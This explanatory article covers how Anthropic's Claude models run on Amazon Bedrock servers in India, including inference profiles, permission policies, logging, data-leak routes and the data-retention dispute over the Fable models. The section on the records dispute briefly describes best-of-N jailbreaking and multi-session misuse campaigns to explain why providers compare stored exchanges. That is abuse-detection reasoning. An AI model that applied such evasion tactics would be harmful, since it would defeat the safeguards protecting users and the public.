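# In-country processing of Claude requests in India through Amazon Bedrock

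## What did Anthropic announce, and what has been delivered?

Claude is a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic. The models take in text and images and reply in text, and businesses use them for tasks such as programming, customer service and document review. Since 5 October 2026, organisations in India have been able to use some Claude models on servers inside the country. Anthropic had promised this two months earlier. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, runs the servers and sells access to the models through its service Amazon Bedrock. The option is meant for banks, insurers, telecoms companies and government bodies, which hold data that they must keep in India or would rather not send abroad.

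### Inference, Regions and the vocabulary of location

A prompt is whatever a customer sends to the model, such as a question or an instruction, often with a document attached. The model's reply is the output. Inference is the process of turning a prompt into an output. Open Magazine's *The Indianisation of Anthropic* defines it as the process by which an AI answers queries or carries out tasks. The Indian offer does not include training, the long computation that produces a model.

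Location matters because the machine that runs the model needs the prompt in readable form. If a bank in Pune asks Claude to summarise a customer's loan file and that machine is in Oregon, the file goes to Oregon, even if it stays there only briefly and nobody keeps a copy.

Amazon Bedrock lets AWS customers call models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, from their own software. The bank's programmers write an application that sends the prompts, so its staff do not chat in Bedrock itself. AWS acts as the data processor for Claude on Bedrock, as InfoQ (2026) noted when comparing it with a newer product that Anthropic runs itself.

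AWS groups its data centres into named Regions. India has two: Mumbai (ap-south-1 in AWS's codes) and Hyderabad (ap-south-2). On Bedrock, the Region to which a customer sends a request (the source Region) can differ from the Region where the model processes it (the destination Region). A request sent to Mumbai is therefore not necessarily processed there, and the two Regions can be on different continents.

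AWS's *Regional availability by models* defines three arrangements that determine where Bedrock may process a request. With in-Region inference, the request stays in the single Region that the customer specified. With geographic inference, Bedrock may send it to any of several Regions within a defined area, such as India, the United States, the European Union or Japan. With global inference, Bedrock may send it to any supported commercial Region in the world. The customer chooses between geographic and global inference with an inference profile, an identifier that replaces the model's name in the request. The worldwide profile begins with "global." and the India profile with "in.", a prefix that is nearly all the customer sees of the new service.

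The announcements repeatedly refer to data residency, data localisation and data sovereignty, which people often treat as the same thing. Data residency means that data is stored or processed in a given country. A data localisation rule legally requires this for certain kinds of data. A company under no such rule may still want residency because its board or customers prefer it. A company can also run all its inference in India and still break a localisation rule, if the rule covers stored copies and one of them is in Singapore. Data sovereignty is the broader claim that the country's own law and institutions control the data and that no foreign power can compel its disclosure. A server in Hyderabad owned by an American company provides residency but does not guarantee sovereignty.

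People selling and buying the service often use "data sovereignty" loosely. In its comparison, AWS recommends geographic inference for "data sovereignty requirements", though it is describing routing. When the service opened, Mohit Kapoor, chief technology officer of the Mahindra Group, called data sovereignty a business imperative and, in the same sentence, spoke of keeping data within Indian borders, which is residency.

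### Nine weeks from promise to launch

Indian customers could use Claude through Bedrock well before August 2026. *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS blog post reprinted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, explained how to do so with global inference. A request could start in Mumbai, but AWS did not commit to processing it in India. This was still true of a new model in July 2026, when its page in AWS's Bedrock documentation, *Claude Sonnet 5*, listed only global inference from both Indian Regions. That month, Anthropic's documentation for older models, *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, listed prefixes for the United States, the European Union, Japan and Asia Pacific, but none for India.

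*Anthropic May Store User Data in India as Local Claude Usage Surges*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article relaying a story in The Economic Times, reported that Anthropic was considering whether to store client data in Indian data centres and was exploring partnerships with AWS. Anthropic later announced a commitment about processing data, which is different from storing it.

At the start of August 2026, most likely on Monday the 3rd, Anthropic announced that Claude would be available with in-country inference through Amazon Bedrock "in the coming weeks", so that "requests sent through the India endpoint are processed on servers in India". Shinde (2026) reported this on the 4th in *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency*, and NDTV's undated *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* appears to have been online a day earlier. NDTV carried Anthropic's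 statement at length, but its version had no launch date or list of models. Much of the rest of the statement concerned the Bengaluru office that Anthropic (2026) had opened in February, a programme for partner firms, free credits for Indian researchers, and work with the organisation Karya on testing Claude in Indian languages.

Anthropic also said that Claude deployments through Bedrock have the audit trails and access controls that risk and compliance teams ask for. These are general Bedrock features and do not affect where the model runs. They were available to an Indian bank using global inference in July.

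On 18 August, about two weeks after Anthropic's promise, AWS announced Indian inference profiles for the OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna in *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). So Bedrock could already confine requests to the Indian Regions almost seven weeks before Anthropic made this available to Claude customers.

Anthropic announced the opening of the service on Monday 5 October, nine weeks after committing in August to launch it in the "coming weeks". According to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Irina Ghose, Anthropic's managing director for India, presented the launch as fulfilling that commitment. Reliance, the conglomerate, and CRED, a financial-technology company, had tested the service in private preview, a trial open only to selected customers. Sandeep Dutta, who heads AWS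 in India and South Asia, confirmed in the same report that servers in India would process the requests.

The launch statement listed Claude models "including" Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Opus is Anthropic's heavier line, Haiku is its light and fast one, and Sonnet is in between. AWS's documentation confirms the statement for Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* describes an India profile that accepts requests in Mumbai or Hyderabad and routes them only to those two Regions, and its *Claude Haiku 4.5* describes the same arrangement. The evidence for Sonnet 5 is weaker. The July page predates the launch, and the later technical confirmation comes from a personal blog, Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, which lists an "in." profile among those that Sonnet 5 offers. Together with Anthropic's statement, this is reasonable ground for counting Sonnet 5 as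 delivered too. At the start of November, AWS still offered the newer 5.5 versions of all three lines from India only with global inference.

AWS's documentation of its routing is good evidence that the option exists and that AWS has committed to a list of destinations. It is weaker evidence of what happens to each request, because AWS is describing its own service. Anthropic promised in-country processing in August, and customers could buy it by October.

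### What the promise covers

Anthropic's actual commitment is narrower than the headlines suggested. It covers only requests, and only those that arrive by one route. Shinde's summary of the August statement was that local processing ensures prompts and responses remain within India. A news-agency story, published as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Claude AI In-Country Inference To India via Amazon Bedrock*, said the service helps regulated sectors keep sensitive data in the country. In October, the opening summary of Rediff's *Why Anthropic's Claude AI Is Now Processing Data Within India* (2026) went further and said all data processing occurs within the country's jurisdiction. Anthropic encouraged this reading. In August, Ghose spoke of what becomes possible "when that data can stay in India", and the statement mentioned personal data that cannot leave the country.

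In Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India*, Ghose first specified that the undertaking covers requests sent through the India endpoint, then described customers using Claude "with every request processed within the country". That description is true only for customers who have made sure their requests take the India route, a condition that is easily overlooked. "Endpoint" ordinarily means the network address to which software sends its requests, so the word suggests that using a separate Indian address is enough. In AWS's documentation, the choice that matters is the inference profile. From Mumbai, a customer can call Opus 5 with either the India profile or the global one. AWS's sample code for Opus 5 uses the global profile, so a programmer who copies it and changes only the Region to Mumbai will have a working application but no assurance that inference takes place in India.

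"Processed" also has a narrow meaning here. It covers the time during which the model reads the prompt and writes the output, but not what anyone keeps afterwards, where, or for how long. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* has one rule for where prompts and outputs may travel and others for where AWS stores data. The undertaking also doesn't cover the rest of a customer's application. A bank's assistant could run its Claude request in Hyderabad but take its documents from a database in one country and write its logs in another.

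Finally, "on servers in India" specifies only the servers' location. It does not specify who owns them, which companies' staff can access them or which governments can make demands of those companies. It also does not establish that a customer complies with Indian law. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* noted that AWS's announcement of the OpenAI launch did not establish that a deployment using the Indian option was automatically compliant. The same reasoning applies to Claude, because only the model differs, not the service.

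### Other ways of using Claude

Anthropic's August and October commitments, as NDTV and Business Standard reported them, mention only Amazon Bedrock. Most people use Claude in other ways, through its website, its phone app or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Companies also buy access directly from Anthropic through its API (the interface by which one program calls another), or from Google's and Microsoft's clouds. An employee of an Indian insurer who pastes a claim file into the Claude app therefore does not benefit from the commitments, even if the insurer's own software uses the India profile.

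Claude Code is a partial exception. A company can configure it to call models through Bedrock instead of through Anthropic, so in principle it could use an India profile. Neither announcement covers this setup.

The most likely source of confusion is Claude Platform on AWS, a similarly named product that Anthropic introduced in spring 2026. Customers sign in and pay through their AWS accounts, but Anthropic operates the product and processes the data outside AWS's infrastructure boundary. InfoQ reported that its inference locations at launch were "global" and the United States. A purchasing department that asks for "Claude on AWS" could end up with either product, and only Bedrock has the India profile. Anthropic's own API also has a setting that confines inference to the United States.

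Bedrock's rivals Google Cloud and Microsoft also sell Claude models. Indian companies were using them on Google Cloud before August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. It is unclear whether either company will commit to running Claude only on Indian servers, and a regulated buyer would want the answer in a contract. A cloud company with data centres in India may still process requests elsewhere. AWS, for example, had two Indian Regions in July 2026 and still processed Sonnet 5 requests from them under a worldwide profile.

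On 2 December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers can also run Claude in their own data centres, on AWS-supplied AI systems called AWS AI Factories. Amazon aims this option at regulated industries in general, and it is not an extension of the Indian service. Unlike the India profile, it would let an Indian institution with a suitable building and a large enough budget choose the premises as well as the country.

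## How is a request kept inside India?

Whether a Claude request stays in India depends on which inference profile the customer's programmers specify in it. A bank can use permissions and organisation-wide policies to block requests that specify the wrong profile, and can check its logs afterwards for any that were not blocked.

AWS's fullest published account of Indian routing covers OpenAI's models, not Claude. *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* (August 2026) describes the route, the permissions and the logs. Most of it concerns Bedrock itself and should also apply to Claude. AWS's pages for the individual Claude models confirm the profile names, the Regions and the endpoint. For permissions and log entries, a Claude customer in India has to combine the OpenAI post with examples that AWS wrote for Claude in the United States and Switzerland.

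### One request, from Mumbai and back

Suppose the bank in Pune runs its loan-file application in AWS's Mumbai Region. The application sends Bedrock's Mumbai endpoint a request containing the file, an instruction to summarise it and the model name, `in.anthropic.claude-opus-5`, along with credentials that identify the application. AWS encrypts the connection. According to *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland*, an AWS guide for customers in Zurich, a customer can also set up a private link so that the request reaches Bedrock without crossing the public internet.

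Bedrock has two kinds of endpoint, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and only bedrock-runtime serves the three launch models in India. AWS offers Opus 5 on bedrock-mantle in Virginia, Ireland and Melbourne, among other places, but not in either Indian Region. The "India endpoint" in Anthropic's statement therefore consists of two bedrock-runtime addresses, one in Mumbai and one in Hyderabad, used with the right profile.

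Bedrock checks whether the application may use that profile and model, and refuses the request if it may not. If the application has permission, Bedrock sends the request to Mumbai or Hyderabad, depending on which has spare capacity. The bank can't choose between them. AWS describes this kind of routing as primarily a way to pool computing capacity, so that a customer can use machines in two Regions when traffic peaks.

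If Bedrock picks Hyderabad, the loan file travels there encrypted over Amazon's own network. The model writes the summary, and Bedrock returns it to the application through Mumbai. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* states that AWS manages the machines that do this and that Anthropic's staff have no access to them. AWS bills the bank, counts its quota usage and writes its log entries in Mumbai, whichever Region processed the request.

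The bank can't confine Opus 5 requests to a single Indian city. AWS sells strict single-Region access to Opus 5 in Seoul, but in Mumbai and Hyderabad it offers only the India and global profiles. Either city satisfies a rule that requires processing in India, but the difference might matter to a bank whose board has approved only the Mumbai site. Leaving Hyderabad disabled in the bank's AWS account doesn't help, because Bedrock can route requests to Regions the customer never enabled, according to AWS's guide to cross-Region inference.

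According to Anthropic, a request to a newer model that gives only the model name, without an inference profile, fails with HTTP code 400 and a message asking for a profile. AWS confirms this for Haiku 4.5. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have no single-Region option in India, so a bare model name should fail there too. Forgetting the profile is therefore a fairly safe mistake. Entering a profile that routes requests worldwide is more dangerous, because the request succeeds.

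### The India profile and the global profile

The India profiles for the other two launch models are `in.anthropic.claude-sonnet-5` and `in.anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0`. A November 2026 version of AWS's Sonnet 5 page lists the Sonnet 5 profile with Mumbai and Hyderabad as its only destinations. This confirms that Anthropic delivered that model, which the July page had left in doubt.

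A request with a global profile goes to the same Mumbai address with the same credentials, and the bank's staff would see no difference in the answer. For Haiku 4.5, AWS lists 33 Regions where a global request may run, including São Paulo, Cape Town and Tokyo. Mumbai and Hyderabad are also on the list, so some global requests from India may well run there, but AWS doesn't commit to running any particular request in either.

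In *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, AWS commits never to change the destination list of a geographic profile, whereas the global lists grow as AWS adds Regions. If AWS opens a third Indian Region and wants to use it, it may create a new profile with a new name, which customers would have to choose to adopt. A compliance officer who approves the India profile is therefore approving only two known Regions, while approval of the global profile extends to data centres that AWS hasn't built yet.

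Even so, AWS tells customers with residency requirements not to rely on the prefix alone. It advises them to send Bedrock a GetInferenceProfile query from every source Region they plan to use and check the destinations it returns. Some profiles have different destinations for different source Regions. In AWS's example, a US profile for an old Claude model could reach Ohio when called from Ohio but not from Oregon.

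Geographies also overlap. AWS explains that a customer calling from Sydney can use the prefix "au.", which keeps requests in Australia, or "apac.", which can send them to any supported Region in Asia Pacific. In early 2026, the Bedrock console in Mumbai likewise listed Asia Pacific profiles for two of Amazon's own Nova models, which could send requests outside India. The current Claude models have no such profile in India, but a bank that uses several companies' models should check each one.

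The reply to GetInferenceProfile also needs careful reading. The part to check is the machine-readable list of models, because the text description can omit a Region. In the example that AWS published for Zurich, the description names six Regions, while the list has those six plus Zurich itself.

Before October 2026, Indian customers could reach recent Claude models on Bedrock only through the global profile, and AWS presented its worldwide routing as an advantage. In an early 2026 post reprinted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, AWS offered Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 through that profile. It said Indian applications get three to five times their normal traffic during Diwali shopping, tax deadlines and cricket tournaments, and argued that worldwide capacity would absorb the surge. The offer was sensible for a shop's recommendation service, but a bank required to process its data in India could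 not have used it for that data.

Indian customers could already run a Claude model entirely in Mumbai before the October launch. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* lists Mumbai among the Regions where that model was available with in-Region inference, meaning that requests sent to Mumbai never left it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024, but it is unclear when service in Mumbai began. AWS kept the model available there until 13 November 2026, two months after closing it in most other Regions, so customers could choose between the old arrangement and the new for more than five weeks after the October launch.

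Claude 3 Haiku, the older model, was a poor substitute for current ones. It was the small, fast model of its generation, and its training data stops in August 2023. It can write about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in one reply, compared with 128,000 for Opus 5. The October launch brought current models to servers in India and added a second Region to share the load.

### Permissions in a bank

AWS customers control access through Identity and Access Management (IAM). Each application has a role with a policy that states what it may do. To call Claude through an India profile, the Pune bank's loan application needs permission for the profile and, separately, for the model in each Region where Bedrock might run it. AWS illustrates this rule with a Claude model and an American profile, and applies it to India with an OpenAI model. Putting Opus 5's names into the same pattern gives the following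 permissions.

| What the role may use | Where | Identifier in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| India profile for Opus 5 | Mumbai, the source Region | `arn:aws:bedrock:ap-south-1:ACCOUNT-ID:inference-profile/in.anthropic.claude-opus-5` |
| Opus 5 | Mumbai | `arn:aws:bedrock:ap-south-1::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-opus-5` |
| Opus 5 | Hyderabad | `arn:aws:bedrock:ap-south-2::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-opus-5` |

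If the bank also wants to send requests from Hyderabad, perhaps as a backup, the role needs permission to use the Hyderabad copy of the profile too. The permissions for the model stay the same.

This policy has no entry for the global profile, so a call that uses the "global." prefix should be refused. AWS also recommends adding a condition, `bedrock:InferenceProfileArn`, which limits the model permissions to calls made through the named profile. If someone later gives the role access to another profile, the permission to use Opus 5 doesn't extend to that profile.

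A role policy protects a role only if somebody has written the policy carefully. A large bank may have hundreds of roles, and a developer's test role often has far wider permissions than a production application's role. A bank would therefore also want a service control policy (SCP), which limits what every role in the covered accounts can do.

To block global inference, a bank can deny one Region value in its SCP. A global request has no fixed destination, and AWS states that customers who want global inference must allow requests whose Region is given as "unspecified". If the SCP denies that value, nobody in the covered accounts should be able to use a global profile, whatever their role permits. The block covers every model, including the 5.5 versions of Claude, which had no India profile at the start of November. The bank could use those versions in a separate account that is exempt from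 the block and holds no customer data.

An SCP can also be too strict. Security teams commonly block every Region their company doesn't use. Suppose the Pune bank runs all its systems in Mumbai and has blocked every other Region, including Hyderabad. When its programmers switch to the India profile, their requests fail, even though Mumbai is open and could have processed them. AWS warns Indian customers about this case.

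AWS's pages differ slightly on when a request fails. According to the description of inference profiles, it fails if the customer has blocked any destination Region, but according to the description of geographic inference, it fails when Bedrock tries to route it to a blocked Region. If the second description is accurate, the bank's tests might succeed while Mumbai has spare capacity, and the application might start failing later under load.

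In both versions, the request fails with an error rather than going abroad. To fix this, the bank allows Bedrock's inference actions in Hyderabad as well as Mumbai. It can keep all other actions in Hyderabad blocked and use the profile condition to limit the exception.

### What the log records

AWS CloudTrail records the calls that a customer's accounts make. By default, its entry for a Bedrock call includes details such as the time and the role that made the call, but not the prompt or the output. The entry also gives the source Region in `awsRegion` and the destination Region, where the call ran, in `inferenceRegion` under `additionalEventData`.

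AWS has published part of a real entry for a Claude request, made to Sonnet 4.5 through the European profile on 7 October 2025. The entry lists the source as `eu-central-2` (Zurich) and the inference Region as `eu-south-2` (Spain). It also includes the profile's full identifier, so a reader can see both what the application requested and where the request went.

If Bedrock sends the Pune bank's loan file to Hyderabad, the log entry should show `ap-south-1` as the source Region and `ap-south-2` as the inference Region. AWS says the inference Region for the India profile is always one of these two. AWS wrote this about OpenAI's models, but there is little reason to expect Claude in India to differ, because the field is part of Bedrock's logging and also appears in the Zurich entry for a Claude request.

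A bank that wants to use these entries as evidence needs to interpret an empty `inferenceRegion` correctly. According to the AWS post at HKU SPACE AI Hub, the field can be blank when the source Region handled the request itself. An auditor who counts blanks as missing evidence would therefore raise a false alarm, and one who searches only for foreign Region codes should still confirm that the source Region of each blank entry was in India.

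CloudTrail also shows only the past 90 days of entries by default, so a bank whose auditors come once a year must set up longer storage itself. The same post includes a ready-made search for a longer-term store, which lists the time, source, destination and role of each call made through two of Bedrock's programming interfaces, Invoke and Converse. Opus 5 also accepts calls through Anthropic's own interface, Messages. The search as written might skip those calls, so a bank that uses Messages should check what name CloudTrail gives them.

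The most serious gap is that AWS logs each request only in its source Region. If a developer at the bank copies AWS's sample code for Opus 5 unchanged, the code calls Bedrock in Virginia, which makes Virginia the source Region, and the log entry is stored there. An auditor who reads only the Mumbai log would see that every request in it was correctly processed in India and would miss the one sent to Virginia. The auditor therefore has to search every Region in every account the bank holds. A policy that blocks the use of Bedrock outside India would prevent the call.

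### How data can still leave

The simplest way for a request to leave India is through a wrong profile name, which programmers can have good reasons to choose. If the India profile runs short of capacity and requests start to fail, programmers can switch to the global profile, which has more, by changing a few letters of the name. AWS also advertises the global profile as about 10 per cent cheaper.

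Haiku 4.5 can normally produce structured outputs, which are replies in a fixed format that other software can read without error, such as a form with named fields. AWS does not support this through the India profile, and tells customers who need it to use "a different inference profile or endpoint that supports the feature". From Mumbai or Hyderabad, the only other profile for Haiku 4.5 is the global one, and the alternative endpoint doesn't exist in India, so a programmer who follows this advice has to send the data outside the India profile's control. The bank can avoid this by asking for the format in the prompt and checking the reply with its own software, though that is less reliable.

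Connected tools can send data abroad even when the request uses the right profile. AWS lists several tools that work with Opus 5, including ones for using a browser, running commands and controlling a computer. With these client tools, the model writes an instruction, such as a page to open or a command to run, and the customer's software carries it out and sends back the result.

Suppose the bank lets Claude check a borrower's employer online. The model, running in Hyderabad, writes a web search that contains the borrower's name and company. The bank's software sends that search to a provider whose servers may be anywhere. CloudTrail will correctly show inference in India, because the name left afterwards, through the bank's own network connection. Data can leave the same way when a command uploads a file, or when the application calls a translation service before it shows the summary to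 a customer. Keeping this data in the country requires controls on the application's outgoing traffic, which Bedrock profiles don't provide.

Prompts can also leave India through logs. Separately from CloudTrail, Bedrock can save the full text of each request and reply. This feature, model invocation logging, is off by default, and AWS keeps the logs in the source Region once the customer turns it on. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* recommends that customers log their activity on at least a rolling 30-day basis so that they can investigate misuse. A bank that follows this recommendation holds a month of loan files in its logs. If its security team gathers all logs in Singapore, or pays an American firm to monitor them, the loan files go with them. Separate settings and exceptions govern what AWS itself may keep.

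### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check much of this without relying on anyone's description. The auditor can read the role policies and SCPs, and call GetInferenceProfile to see which destinations AWS has configured for the India profile. An easy way to test the block is to use the application's role to call the global profile with a harmless prompt and see whether Bedrock refuses. The test is worth repeating from Virginia. The auditor can then compare the application's own count of requests with the number of CloudTrail entries, which should reveal any calls that the search missed.

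Together these checks can show that the bank asked for Indian processing every time and had closed the other routes on Bedrock, but not that a machine in Hyderabad did the work. AWS both writes the `inferenceRegion` value and runs the routing it describes. If a fault affected both the routing and the log, the customer would have no second record to compare them with. The customer also relies on AWS's word that prompts and outputs don't leave the geography in transit, since the traffic runs over Amazon's private network.

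Timing the replies wouldn't show whether a request stayed in India either. A request that crosses an ocean takes longer, but the network accounts for very little of the wait. AWS measured delays of 5 to 29 milliseconds from Zurich to its other European Regions, while a large model typically takes seconds to write an answer. A round trip from Mumbai to Virginia would add more, but still too little to detect reliably when one summary takes four seconds and the next takes nine.

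Any cloud customer, whatever the country or service, relies on the provider to report where its machines are. AWS would risk a great deal by falsifying a log field that it sells to banks as audit evidence. A misconfigured application that sends requests abroad is much more likely than a false log entry, and the bank can find and fix the misconfiguration itself.

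## What is stored, and who can read it?

After a server in Hyderabad processes the Pune bank's loan file, it may discard the file within seconds or keep a copy for a month. This depends on each model's policy and on a Bedrock setting that is separate from the India profile. AWS's documentation indicates that AWS normally keeps neither the prompt nor the output for the three Claude models in the October launch. For Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable line, a 30-day record is compulsory. In June 2026 AWS told customers it would share this record with Anthropic, but by September it had committed to keeping and reviewing the record itself.

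### How Bedrock decides what to keep

AI providers often store prompts and outputs for a while to look for abuse, such as attempts to write malicious software. Under zero data retention, the provider does not save them to durable storage, though the text still passes through the machine's memory.

Bedrock customers choose among four retention modes. AWS's *Data retention* ranks them from least to most permissive, in the order shown here.

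| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores no prompts or outputs |
| `default` | AWS follows the model's own policy and may store text to detect abuse, but the model's maker doesn't receive it |
| `aws_review` | AWS may store text and have its staff read it, if the model's maker requires human review |
| `provider_data_share` (legacy) | Originally, sharing with the model's maker; AWS now treats it like `aws_review` |

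New accounts start with another value, `inherit`, which means the customer has not chosen a mode. A customer can set a mode for a whole account or for a project, a subdivision of the account that might serve one application. Bedrock uses the project's mode if one is set, then the account's, then the model's default. If the bank sets its account to `none` and one project to `aws_review`, that project's requests run under `aws_review`.

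Projects exist only on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, and the India profiles work only on bedrock-runtime. So only the account's mode and the model's default apply to a Claude request through an India profile. A bank that wants different modes for two applications in India has to put them in separate accounts.

The customer's mode sets the most storage they will allow. Each model also has a list of modes it accepts, called `allowed_modes`. If the list includes `none`, AWS stores nothing, even if the customer has chosen `aws_review`. If the model requires `aws_review` and the customer has chosen `none` or `default`, Bedrock refuses the request with an error, so a bank with a strict setting can lose access to some models.

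Each AWS Region has its own setting. If a bank chooses `none` in Mumbai, Hyderabad stays at `inherit`. It is unclear which setting applies when Bedrock routes a request from one Region to the other, so the bank should choose `none` in both.

### Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5

The evidence is clearest for Opus 5. AWS (2026) announced the model on 24 July and said that Bedrock offers it with zero data retention "enabled by default".

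AWS states that it has not changed data retention for Claude models released before Fable 5, which include Haiku 4.5. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, data from those models, including Haiku, stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never saw it. AWS could still have been storing that data, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models whose prompts and outputs AWS stores to detect abuse, and the only Claude models on the list belong to the Fable line.

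Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, three weeks after Fable 5, so the statement about earlier models doesn't cover it. In its launch notice, AWS (2026) said that Bedrock keeps customers' data within AWS infrastructure, but that would be true even if AWS kept every prompt for a month. The better evidence is that Sonnet 5 is missing from AWS's lists of Claude models with compulsory retention. The current list, on AWS's main documentation site, names Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Older copies name only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

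The June version of AWS's *Data retention* page used Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data AWS retains. The current version uses it as an example of a model whose data AWS does not retain. AWS may have corrected an error or changed its practice, but a compliance officer relying on the June version would now have the wrong answer.

The bank can test whether Sonnet 5 requires retention by setting its account's retention mode to `none` in both Indian Regions and sending a harmless prompt. If the model requires retention, Bedrock should refuse the request. Programmers can also look up the model's `allowed_modes` through bedrock-mantle in a Region that offers it, such as Ireland, without sending any customer data.

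Choosing `none` also protects the bank if a model's policy changes. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, complained in June that AWS hadn't explained how customers would learn of such a change. If AWS began storing Sonnet 5 prompts under the `default` mode, a bank using `inherit` might not notice, whereas requests from a bank using `none` would fail.

A large bank can use a service control policy to stop anyone from choosing a mode other than `none`, but the policy doesn't switch existing accounts to `none`. *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization*, a July 2026 guide on AWS's customer forum, warns that accounts stay at `inherit` until somebody changes them. The guide includes a script that switches every account to `none`, but only in one Region, which is Virginia by default. If an Indian bank ran the script without changing the Region,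 its settings in Mumbai and Hyderabad would stay the same.

### The 30-day rule for Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted customers. It classed both as Covered Models, meaning models whose abilities pose a higher risk if misused. Anthropic's document *Covered Models* set a minimum retention period of 30 days for these models' prompts and outputs on every platform and ruled out zero data retention.

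On Bedrock, customers had to choose `provider_data_share` before they could use Fable 5. AWS said in its launch post that Anthropic required human review as well as retention, and warned that customers' data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

By contrast, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that data retained from Bedrock stays in AWS. Farris pointed out that both accounts could be true if the records were stored in AWS and Anthropic's software and reviewers read them there. He wrote that neither company had confirmed this in writing, so a customer couldn't be sure where its data was or who could read it.

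Fable 5 was then unavailable for almost three weeks. On 12 June, according to InfoQ, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users because of a US export control directive. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Fable 5 was back on 1 July. Another Classmethod test early that month, *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, showed that the model still required data sharing and accepted only the `provider_data_share` mode.

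AWS introduced the `aws_review` mode in a post on 1 September, the day Fable 5.1 launched. In this mode, AWS keeps prompts and outputs inside its own boundary for up to 30 days. Amazon's staff carry out any human review, and Anthropic doesn't receive the data. A week later, IT Brief Australia reported that customers still using the older mode no longer shared data with Anthropic either.

At about the same time, AWS removed a sentence from its contract about transferring content to Anthropic. *AWS Service Terms* (2026), a record by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, includes the sentence in the copy of 21 August but not in the one captured early on 2 September, which was still the evening of 1 September in the United States. The change therefore most likely took effect on 1 September or shortly before. ConductAtlas still told readers that choosing the review option would send their content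 to Anthropic, which AWS's documentation contradicts.

AWS states that it doesn't share content with model makers "today", which leaves open whether Anthropic received prompts sent between June and the end of August. An Indian company that used Fable 5 in those months would have to ask AWS.

AWS's current pages also differ on how much its staff may read. According to the page on abuse detection, software checks all Fable traffic and people may review the exchanges it flags. The retention page allows AWS to review any request to a model of this kind. A bank deciding whether to send customer data to Fable should assume that AWS may review any request.

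### The dispute over records

Anthropic argues that some misuse can be detected only by comparing many exchanges. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks one prompt at a time and then discards it can't count the attempts. Anthropic says that comparing exchanges is also necessary to detect espionage and extortion campaigns that divide their work among many sessions and accounts.

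Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, says that some of the misuse the company had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief who ran such a campaign with the Pune bank's credentials would look like the bank, even if none of its staff were involved. Anthropic also said that it didn't want the records for training and had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

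Farris objected on behalf of customers who had chosen Bedrock to keep their data away from the model's maker. Without that separation, he wrote, Bedrock was just Anthropic's service "with fewer features". Anthropic would also have access to the data, so customers would have to amend contracts, update their lists of data processors and check their legal basis for each use. InfoQ found similar reactions on Reddit, where a practitioner in Germany called the requirement a deal breaker and a user with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires.

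He also criticised how AWS introduced the change. On launch day, AWS published instructions for switching on sharing for a whole account with a single call. It later published the policy for blocking this, without an announcement.

Anthropic accepted much of the complaint. It reported that many companies, especially regulated ones, had found it difficult to use models with data retention. Some handle legal or unpublished financial information that only their own cleared staff may read. In response, Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. The banks it named were all American. The system lets a customer store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans for patterns of misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

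Under this design, the records that Anthropic says it needs still exist, but its staff don't have to read them. Anthropic's argument for keeping records is sound, because nobody can compare exchanges that the provider has deleted. But it doesn't establish that Anthropic itself must hold the records, and the new design doesn't require it to. The arrangement does depend on the customer acting on a warning, even when the suspect is one of its own employees.

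Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading and writing the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer's security team also has to assign people to handle the queue of warnings.

### The exemption that ends in December

Customers eligible for the new safeguards can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until 31 December 2026. AWS limits the exemption to "internal use", which probably rules out a chatbot for a bank's customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) is too broad a headline, because the exemption is temporary and other customers must still accept the 30-day record.

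When zero data retention ends in December, AWS will keep all of the eligible customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. The plan is for those customers to hold the records in their own storage by then. In September, Anthropic aimed to make this option widely available "later this fall". A customer still waiting for it in January would have to let AWS store its prompts or stop using the models. AWS now offers zero data retention to eligible customers for every Claude model that otherwise requires a record, but it is unclear whether the December date also applies to Fable 5.2.

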